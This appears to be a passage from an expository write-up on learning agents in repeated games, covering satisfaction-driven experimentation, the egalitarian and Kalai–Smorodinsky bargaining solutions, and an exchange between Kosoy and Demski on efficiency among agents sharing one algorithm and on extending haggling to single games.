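If a player's satisfaction is its payoff, the players settle at (2, 2). Satisfaction could instead be the payoff divided by the most the player could get while the other still gets at least 0. Those maximums are 4 for Row and 8/3 for Column, so at (2, 2) Row's satisfaction is 0.5 and Column's is 0.75. Row then experiments with probability ε^0.5, which is much larger than Column's ε^0.75 when ε is tiny, and this soon upsets the arrangement. At (2.4, 1.6), both players have a satisfaction of 0.6 and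 experiment with probability ε^0.6, and this outcome lasts longer than any other.

The two measures of satisfaction lead to the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The theorem also applies to both test games, where it selects the same two solutions, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point.

The model also explains why unforgiving strategies don't last. If both players defect after anything but mutual cooperation, one slip by either player ends cooperation, and it resumes only if both slip at the same time. The players therefore spend most of their time defecting, get a payoff of about 0, and start to experiment.

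This rule selects one outcome, whereas haggling leaves a range. But which outcome it selects depends on f, which describes the players' temperaments. A player gains by being hard to please, as a haggler gains by being ambitious. If Row were only half as satisfied as Column by the same payoff, the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma would end at (2.8, 1.4) instead of (2, 2).

The theorem also leaves out some games in which nobody has a reason to oppose the efficient outcome. Suppose two players get (2, 1) if they meet at one place, (1, 1) if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. Only (2, 1) is efficient, but if satisfaction is simply the payoff, the players are not equally satisfied there, so the theorem doesn't apply. Jindani can show only that each gets at least 1. The first haggling conjecture covers this kind of game.

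### Efficiency among users of one algorithm

In an online exchange about what to demand of learners, Kosoy doubted that any group of good agents should be expected to reach an efficient outcome. Demski replied that this was too much to ask with arbitrary opponents, but that it seemed reasonable to ask for an algorithm that reaches efficient outcomes with other agents using it.

This restriction is sensible because no learner can make tit for tat play an efficient pattern that it isn't programmed to play, and a learner shouldn't fail the test for that. The restriction also avoids the argument that no player is best against all opponents.

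Kosoy agreed that the idea was worth studying but asked what counts as the same algorithm, and whether cooperating with its own kind makes an algorithm do significantly worse elsewhere. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself trivially meets Demski's demand. If the conjectures hold, haggling would meet it more usefully, because players with different priors and hypotheses could still agree. But a haggler does considerably worse elsewhere because it gives way to any opponent stubborn enough to wait, like the Column that settles for 0.2.

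She also asked whether such a demand is part of rationality at all, or only a useful convention among players who share it. Demski's version doesn't determine the division either, since every point between (1, 2) and (4, 1) in the meeting game would satisfy it.

### From repeated games to a single game

Kosoy defends starting with repeated games by arguing that a learner needs a way to gather evidence. She notes that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, almost any reasonable learning algorithm ends up taking one box, because it finds more money when it does. A player who faces the problem only once has no earlier results to learn from.

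The same difficulty arises in the meeting game. Hagglers may learn to alternate between A and B, but two players who meet once can't, because they would need to know which turn it is. They also have no later rounds in which to abandon a bad hypothesis, and the theorem about true hypotheses guarantees nothing over a single round.

One way around this is for the players to haggle over imagined rounds. Demski's view that players can reach an equilibrium by imagining repeated play suggests this approach, and Kosoy has claimed that haggling carries over to single games if computing time replaces rounds. Imagined rounds take little time, so the long wait would matter less. But both players have to imagine the same rounds. If Row's calculation uses different random choices from Column's, the two may end in different patterns, with Row going to A and Column to B. Transparent players could agree to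 run one shared calculation, but they would first have to agree on its priors, which determine who gets more. And if a player can stop thinking early and fix its demand, the players are back in a commitment race.

The post leaves a harder version of the problem for future work. In a large population, each player meets a new opponent every round and can see that opponent's internal state, including its past experience. This is close to a series of single games between transparent players. Passwords don't help because no two players stay together long enough to establish a pattern. The post tentatively suggests using hypotheses in which larger and larger shares of the population cooperate. Kosoy sees a further obstacle when players read source code, because they would have to learn what the code means by meeting many different opponents, and she has only vague ideas about how to do that.
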